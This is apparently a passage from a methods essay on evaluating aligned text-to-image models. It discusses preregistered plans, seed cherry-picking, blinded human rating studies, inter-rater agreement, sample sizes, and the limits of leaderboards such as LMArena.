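A registered plan is a dated record of the prompts, seeds, settings and tests, written before the test images exist. Bhatnagar used one to fix a picker and a main test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *What to Practice and What to Trust*, which involved many more choices, and reported enough detail to show how much some of them mattered.

The researchers studied distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from images made by another, the teacher. The teacher was the Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Bhatnagar also tested, and most students started from its base model. They wanted to know which prompts and which of the teacher's images to train a student on. They built ten sets of 1,000 training prompts and trained eight students on each set, one for each of eight seeds. These seeds control the random choices in training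 rather than the starting noise for an image, but an author could cherry-pick them in the same way.

The researchers drew three of the seeds at random on 7 November 2026 and the other five on 13 November, each before the training runs that used it. On 13 November they also froze 1,600 new test prompts, the scoring code and a list of comparisons, before scoring any student on those prompts. They reported the results for every seed. The training set with the highest average concentrates on the kinds of prompt the student had failed. The table shows its lead, in points, over three of the other sets on 1,400 of the new prompts, which test counting and positions.

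| Compared with | Least favourable seed | Average of eight seeds | Most favourable seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts of the same types | −0.48 | +1.05 | +3.65 |
| The set that the plan named as the main one | −1.54 | +0.21 | +2.84 |
| Quotas for broad categories | +1.74 | +3.63 | +8.29 |

An author could have picked one seed and reported that targeted prompts beat random ones by 3.65 points. With another seed, random prompts came out slightly ahead. Across all eight seeds, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to +2.22 points, so the study doesn't establish that targeting is better.

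Wang and colleagues also computed an interval that allows for luck in the choice of test prompts but not in training. For the same comparison, it runs from +0.60 to +1.52, which would normally count as a clear win for targeting. The test used 1,400 prompts with four images for each, so it measured those particular students precisely. But a claim about a training method has to apply to future students, and the test couldn't show how a ninth student would turn out.

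They also chose most of their example pictures by rule. For one gallery, they took the first two prompts of each type from a random sample and the same image number for every model, before anyone had looked at an image. For another, they wanted to show a particular error disappearing, so they took the first two prompts where it disappeared and the first where it persisted. They selected that second gallery by outcome, but the caption gives the rule and readers can see a failure.

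### Cost, private plans and later changes

Writing a plan takes little time, but running every seed can take a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues needed only about 35 GPU-hours to train all 80 students, because each run took about 13 minutes on two H100 graphics cards. A company that spends weeks on a single reinforcement learning run can't repeat it eight times, but it can still say that its result describes one trained model, and use many image seeds to measure that model well. Dai and colleagues report 48 seconds per image for Qwen-Image, so another seed for all 1,831 open-ended prompts would take about 24 hours on one card.

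Using fewer seeds also makes estimates less precise. Wang and colleagues used only three of the eight seeds for their more resource-intensive tests. If results vary equally between seeds, a 95% interval from three seeds is about three times as wide as one from eight. When a second judge rescored the comparison with random prompts on three seeds, the interval ran from −3.90 to +7.39, so the result was almost uninformative.

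Researchers can commit to a plan and still explore, if they explore on other prompts first. Wang and colleagues used a separate set of 430 prompts for development. Before the freeze, they also replaced 45 of the new test prompts because the automatic judge misread objects such as scissors and skis. At that point they had looked only at images from the base model and the teacher, so they couldn't have favoured a particular student.

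A private plan is harder to defend. The paper gives the time of the freeze to the second but doesn't link to a public copy, so readers have to trust the researchers about what the plan contained. A public registry would solve this. Authors who fear that rivals will copy their ideas can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan's file, and release the file later. Anyone can then confirm that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. A hash alone doesn't stop an author from preparing ten plans and revealing only the one that worked, so authors should post all their hashes in one place under their names.

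Wang and colleagues had named one training set as the main one in their plan, but after reading the results for nine sets, they made the highest-scoring one their point of reference. They also added a tenth set two days after the freeze. Their registered comparisons between training sets showed differences of about one point or less. The larger difference, a lead of more than three points over broad quotas, came from comparisons they made afterwards.

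Because the authors disclosed the changes, readers can check how much the results depend on them. The training set named in the plan beats the broad quotas by 3.4 points, so the switch hardly affected that result. The paper's largest finding about the teacher's images also wasn't among its registered comparisons. Students scored 5.7 points higher (interval 4.6 to 6.8) when they learned only from images that had passed an automatic check, instead of from the teacher's first attempts. That gain appeared with all eight seeds, so cherry-picking a seed can't explain it. The training set named in the plan showed a similar gain of 4.6 points.

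## Blinded human studies

Researchers can decide in advance which images a study will use, but any claim about human preference still needs people to judge those images. In a blinded study, the raters don't know which model made which image. This stops them from favouring a model because of its name, but it doesn't remove other biases.

### Before the raters see anything

Researchers running a blinded study first need images that nobody has selected. If they add a step that selects the best images from only one model, as in DALL-E's comparison with DF-GAN, hiding the models' names can't correct the result, because raters will still prefer the selected images.

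Researchers should therefore state how they selected each image for the study. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (Maduabuchi, 2026) tests a model that plans the objects in a scene and their relations while generating the image. Its human study excludes every prompt that appears in the paper's main gallery, which is good practice. Maduabuchi also rules out best-of-N for the GenEval 2 scores, but doesn't say whether the human study used it.

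### Hiding names and shuffling sides

*Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 21 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. On average, the assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. An exaggeration of that size would turn a true win rate of 50% into about 61%. The effect in image studies could be larger or smaller, but choosing the better of two pictures is subjective enough for this bias to affect the result.

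Position can also affect people's choices. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left.

If raters tend to pick the image on one side, and the aligned model's image always appears on the same side, the habit counts for or against the model. If a fifth of all votes go to the left-hand image whatever it shows, a useless method whose images are always on the left will win 60% of comparisons. Assigning the sides at random returns the method's expected win rate to 50%. However, a fifth of the votes still don't reflect the raters' preferences, so a true preference of 60% would show up as 58%. Maduabuchi's study randomized the sides separately for every prompt and every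 rater.

### When raters recognise the style

Blinding fails if raters can identify a model by its pictures. Alignment can make this easier, because a model trained to raise a score may give every image the same glossy finish. Even raters who don't know the model's name may realise, after twenty pairs with one glossy image in each, that the glossy images share a source. They may then decide what they think of that source and stop looking closely. Colleagues of the developers are especially poor raters, since they may have seen both models' output for months.

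Researchers can reduce the problem by using outside raters and giving each only a few pairs. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) collected more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people, about 15 each, in sessions of at most three comparisons. They work for Rapidata, which sells this kind of rating service.

Researchers can also check the blinding by asking raters at the end which images they think came from the new model. If raters are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. A higher rate is harder to interpret, because raters may have guessed correctly by assuming that the new model made the better images.

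Votes still have value when a model's style is recognisable. If people like glossy pictures, their votes for them express a real preference. The votes become misleading when people use the style to work out which model made a picture and then vote for that model.

### Asking a precise question

A single question about overall preference can hide a trade-off, because it merges several qualities into one number. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of Stable Diffusion further on 3,350 filtered images. Three trained assessors then compared each new version with the original on four questions. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the new version's win rate was 72% for complexity and 62% for aesthetic quality, but 49% for matching the prompt and 41% for freedom from defects. Its images tended to be more attractive than the original's but also to have more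 defects.

To judge which image matched the prompt better, the assessors compared the main objects first, then the secondary objects, and then any objects the prompt hadn't asked for. Startsev and colleagues chose their training settings on 128 prompts and ran the final test on 500 others, so luck in the tuning could not inflate the reported win rates. They describe the loss of fidelity as marginal, but the largest model scored nine points below an even split on fidelity, a gap about as large as many of the gains reported in papers.

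Maduabuchi gave raters a single instruction, "Choose the image that better satisfies the prompt while preserving overall visual quality." Each rater had to decide whether an attractive image with a missing object was better than a plain one that included everything. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked separately about preference, plausibility and fit to the prompt, and showed raters the prompt only when asking about fit. A model could therefore win on preference with an attractive image that didn't match the prompt. Preference is still a legitimate measure of visual appeal, provided readers know that raters judged it without seeing the prompt.

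### What Otani and colleagues found in 2023

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation. Of these, 18 reported the number of images or prompts, 11 the number of raters, and four the number of ratings per image. None reported inter-annotator agreement. Many used fewer than 100 samples per model, and some showed different models' images at different sizes, which could reveal which model made them. The survey predates nearly all the alignment methods in use today.

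Agreement matters because it shows how much of a rating comes from the image and how much from the person. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the images, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Otani and colleagues tested whether better wording could raise it. They had people rate 200 captioned images, half real photographs and half made by Stable Diffusion, on two five-point scales, one with typical labels and one that described each point more exactly.

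| Question | Alpha with typical wording | Alpha with specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image match the prompt? | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Does the image look real? | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The average of three ratings for prompt match would have a reliability of about 0.18 with the typical wording and 0.51 with the specific wording, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. For realism, the two versions differed in what they asked as well as in how they were worded. The typical version asked about general quality, while the specific one asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, so raters may have agreed more because the specific question was easier.

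Even the better alpha values are low, partly because most of the images matched their captions well. With the specific wording, the Stable Diffusion images averaged 4.18 out of 5 for prompt match and the photographs 4.76. When nearly every image deserves a high mark, raters have few real differences to agree about, and alpha falls even if they are careful.

Raters are sometimes careless. Otani and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and compared several entry requirements. Adults from any country with a long record of approved work spent 12 seconds per task and reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.11 for realism. Workers with Amazon's "Master" status spent 25 seconds and reached 0.53. The first group rated real photographs 0.97 points more realistic than generated images, while the Masters saw a gap of 1.93 points. Inattentive raters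 can hide a real difference even when they have no bias towards either side.

In the main study, Masters rated four models' images and the real photographs for 1,000 captions, with three ratings per image. Rater agreement (alpha) was 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for prompt match, but fell to 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench's harder prompts. The human ratings contradicted both commonly used automatic measures. CogView2 ranked first on FID but third of the four models for realism in the human ratings. Two of the models scored higher than the real photographs on CLIPScore, which measures caption match, although people rated the photographs best.

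Otani and colleagues then asked how many prompts a study needs. They drew 500 samples of each of several sizes from the 1,000 captions and recomputed the models' average scores for each sample. With small samples, the scores overlapped so much that the models' ranking could change from one sample to the next.

In their account of this experiment, the researchers write that their four models needed more than 100 prompts for consistent conclusions, but in the survey they refer to the same experiment and write that a stable ranking needs more than 500. They don't explain the difference. The two numbers could both be right, because the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two models' scores. The closest models were 0.37 points apart for realism but only 0.18 for prompt match. If 100 prompts can separate the first pair, the second needs about 420, assuming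 the ratings vary equally. So 100 is a minimum for telling clearly different models apart, and 500 is safer for close ones. An aligned model may be even closer to its base model, and a gap of 0.1 points would need about 1,400 prompts.

In a smaller experiment on the effect of the number of raters, Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings of each real photograph and each Stable Diffusion image for 13 captions, then drew a few ratings at a time. With few ratings, Stable Diffusion occasionally scored higher than the photographs for prompt match. The researchers recommend reporting statistical significance and effect size, and suggest a gap of more than half a point as a cautious threshold.

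Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, point out that Otani and colleagues' protocol has no standard checks on whether raters are paying attention or have understood the instructions, and that publishing its entry requirements invites people to misrepresent themselves to get the work. The first criticism seems especially fair, since Otani and colleagues noticed many submissions that appeared to come from automated tools.

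### Why more raters can't replace more prompts

If an aligned model wins on 60% of 50 prompts, with one vote per prompt, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. That includes 50%, so the method might have no effect. With 500 prompts, the interval for the same win rate runs from 56% to 64%. A study needs about 190 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% at the usual significance level, and about 780 to detect one of 55%. Bhatnagar's check used 80 prompts, too few to detect either win rate reliably.

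Researchers often try to make up for a short list of prompts by collecting more votes on each. This helps less than they might expect, because raters who look at the same pair of images tend to vote the same way. Let $p$ be the win rate, $n$ the number of prompts, $k$ the number of raters per prompt, and $\rho$ the correlation between two raters' votes on the same prompt. The variance of the measured win rate is

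$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding prompts shrinks the whole expression, while adding raters shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table assumes a win rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.4, close to the agreement in Otani and colleagues' main study.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Total votes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±13.6 points |
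| 50 | 3 | 150 | ±10.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±9.2 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±8.6 points |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.3 points |

A study with 150 prompts and one vote on each is more precise than a study with 50 prompts and unlimited votes on each. Extra votes measure more exactly what people think of those 50 pairs, but the claim is about how the models handle prompts in general. Several raters per prompt are still useful for measuring agreement and spotting careless raters. A study with a limited budget could get both benefits by collecting three votes on a random subset of its prompts and one on the rest.

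Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen tested four models on 282 prompts, with four images per model and prompt. They compared each image with all 12 images from the other models for the same prompt, and collected 26 votes per comparison on each of three questions. Each question therefore received 2,496 votes per prompt, and about 117,000 votes for each pair of models across all prompts. For how well the images fit the prompt, Flux.1 had a final score of 27.36 and DALL-E 3 had 26.76, which corresponds to a 50.6% win rate for Flux.1.

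If all 117,000 votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points, and this tiny lead would be statistically significant. But suppose the share of votes for Flux.1 varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 points. With only 282 prompts, the margin would then be about 1.8 points however many people vote, and the lead could easily be due to the choice of prompts.

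The voting also couldn't correct for faulty images. After finishing the paper, the researchers discovered that an error had spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 prompts. They estimate that this affected 1.5% of all comparisons and consider it negligible. But if all four images for each of those prompts were faulty, the error affected 6.7% of the comparisons involving Stable Diffusion, which could have lowered its win rate by about three percentage points.

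Researchers can use a bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the win rate that accounts for votes being grouped by prompt. A program draws prompts at random from the study's list, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original list. It includes all of a prompt's votes each time that prompt is drawn, then recomputes the win rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If it drew individual votes instead, it would treat three people's agreement about one pair as three independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

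### Two studies from 2026

In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) aligned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 512 pairs of images, each a real photograph and a damaged copy of it. Their human study is typical of the smaller studies, while Maduabuchi's is larger and more fully described.

| | Chen and colleagues | Maduabuchi |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 60, from four categories | 200 |
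| Raters | 18 participants | Three judgements per pair |
| Order of the images | Random | Random for each prompt and rater |
| Model identity | Not stated | Hidden |
| Ties | Counted when votes split evenly | Not allowed |
| Win rate counts | Prompts won by majority vote | Individual votes |
| Uncertainty | No intervals | Bootstrap over prompts |

Chen and colleagues' raters preferred the aligned model overall. The paper gives exact win rates for two categories, anime and concept art, and uses them to argue that training on photographs also improves other styles. The aligned model beat the base model on 73.33% of prompts in each category, and beat a version trained with DPO on 60% and 66.67%. Each category has only 15 prompts, so these rates represent 11, 9 and 10 wins. The two decimal places suggest more precision than the data support. The 95% interval for 11 wins out of 15 runs from 45%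 to 92%, so neither category on its own shows that the method helped. Even over all 60 prompts, a model would need to win about 39, or 65%, to rule out an even contest by the usual standard.

The majority vote also makes the win rates look larger. Suppose that, on every prompt, each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the aligned image. If all 18 participants vote on each pair, the aligned model would win about 74% of the prompts, tie on 13% and lose 13%. With three raters per prompt and no ties, it would win 65%. A majority vote is a reasonable way to settle which image is better, but the resulting win rate isn't comparable with one that counts individual votes.

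Maduabuchi counted individual votes. The new model won 56.8% of its 600 judgements, a matched model without the scene plan won 48.7%, and FLUX.1-dev won 45.2%. The described method includes bootstrap intervals, but the results table omits them. If all 600 votes were independent, the interval for the new model would run from about 53% to 61%. If the three raters always agreed, it would run from 50% to 64%. The true interval lies somewhere between these, so there is probably some real evidence that the new model is better, but it is not strong.

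This study used 200 prompts and careful blinding, but it compared each model with a mixture of the other two. The 56.8% figure therefore doesn't show how often the new model beat its matched baseline, the comparison that would isolate the effect of the scene plan. Neither paper reports inter-annotator agreement, although both collected several votes on each pair and could have calculated it.

### Public voting sites

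LMArena and similar sites run a blinded comparison continuously. They turn visitors' votes into ratings, usually on the Elo scale from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts a win rate:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 69 points corresponds to a win rate of about 60%, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%.

The site's visitors write the prompts, so developers can't choose them, and new ones arrive every day. This removes much of the cherry-picking that affects galleries. But the ratings reflect what these visitors ask for and like, and the visitors may differ from the people who will use the model. Developers also control what happens between the prompt and the picture, so voters may be judging the best of several images without knowing it.

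Visitors to an open voting site may also recognise a model's style. If 10% of voters recognise one of two equally good models and always vote for it, its win rate will rise from 50% to 55%, which adds about 35 points to its lead on the Elo scale. An ordinary study can screen its raters beforehand, but an open site has to detect such votes afterwards.

A developer could also enter several versions under temporary names and publish only the highest-rated one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had let some companies do this with chatbots, and that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The same practice would inflate ratings for image models. With a margin of error of 13 points, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 10 points too high on average. The site can prevent this by discarding the trial votes and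 rating the chosen version on new votes.

The votes are now also used to train models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million LMArena votes and combined it with automatic checks on whether an image follows its prompt. All of them have ties to Arena Intelligence, the company behind LMArena. They used these rewards to train two image models on prompts from the site's visitors, then entered the trained models on the site. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 to 1,202. If the published margins are independent 95% intervals, this gain corresponds to a win rate between 57% and 62% over the original model. Ideogram 4 rose by about 20 points, to 1,224, which put it ahead of every open model on the list.

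These gains come from blinded votes, and Ban and colleagues reported ratings for both versions of FLUX.2-dev that they entered. But the voters and prompts in the test came from the same site as those in the training data. A model can learn these voters' taste, and its rating will then overstate how much other people would like it. Rivals without access to the votes are also at a disadvantage. In the researchers' automatic tests, the trained model's win rate against its base model was 53.7% when the reward model was trained on about 10,000 votes and 64.2% when it was trained on all of them.

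Training on the votes alone worked badly. One automatic judge preferred the resulting model to the base model 50.7% of the time, and another only 41.7%. When the researchers used only a preference reward, the score kept rising after the pictures had begun to get worse. Their first combined version still had two recurring faults: garbled lettering that nobody had requested, and pictures that looked like photographs when the prompt asked for an illustration. The final version, which combined training runs with and without penalties for these faults, won 66.0% of comparisons by the first judge and 57.2% by the second.

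The site's votes may not have been essential. When Ban and colleagues replaced their reward model with PickScore, which anyone can download, the final version had a win rate of 62.6% with the first judge and 62.3% with the second. The two judges therefore ranked the reward models differently.

Researchers also use the site's rankings to test automatic judges. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model compare edited images in pairs. To support the method, they showed that its ranking correlated at 0.86 with LMArena's, compared with 0.36 when images were scored one at a time. If models learn to please the site's voters, a judge that agrees with the site will reward the same habits, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. A developer who trains on a site's votes can test for this by running a separate blinded study with prompts and raters from elsewhere.
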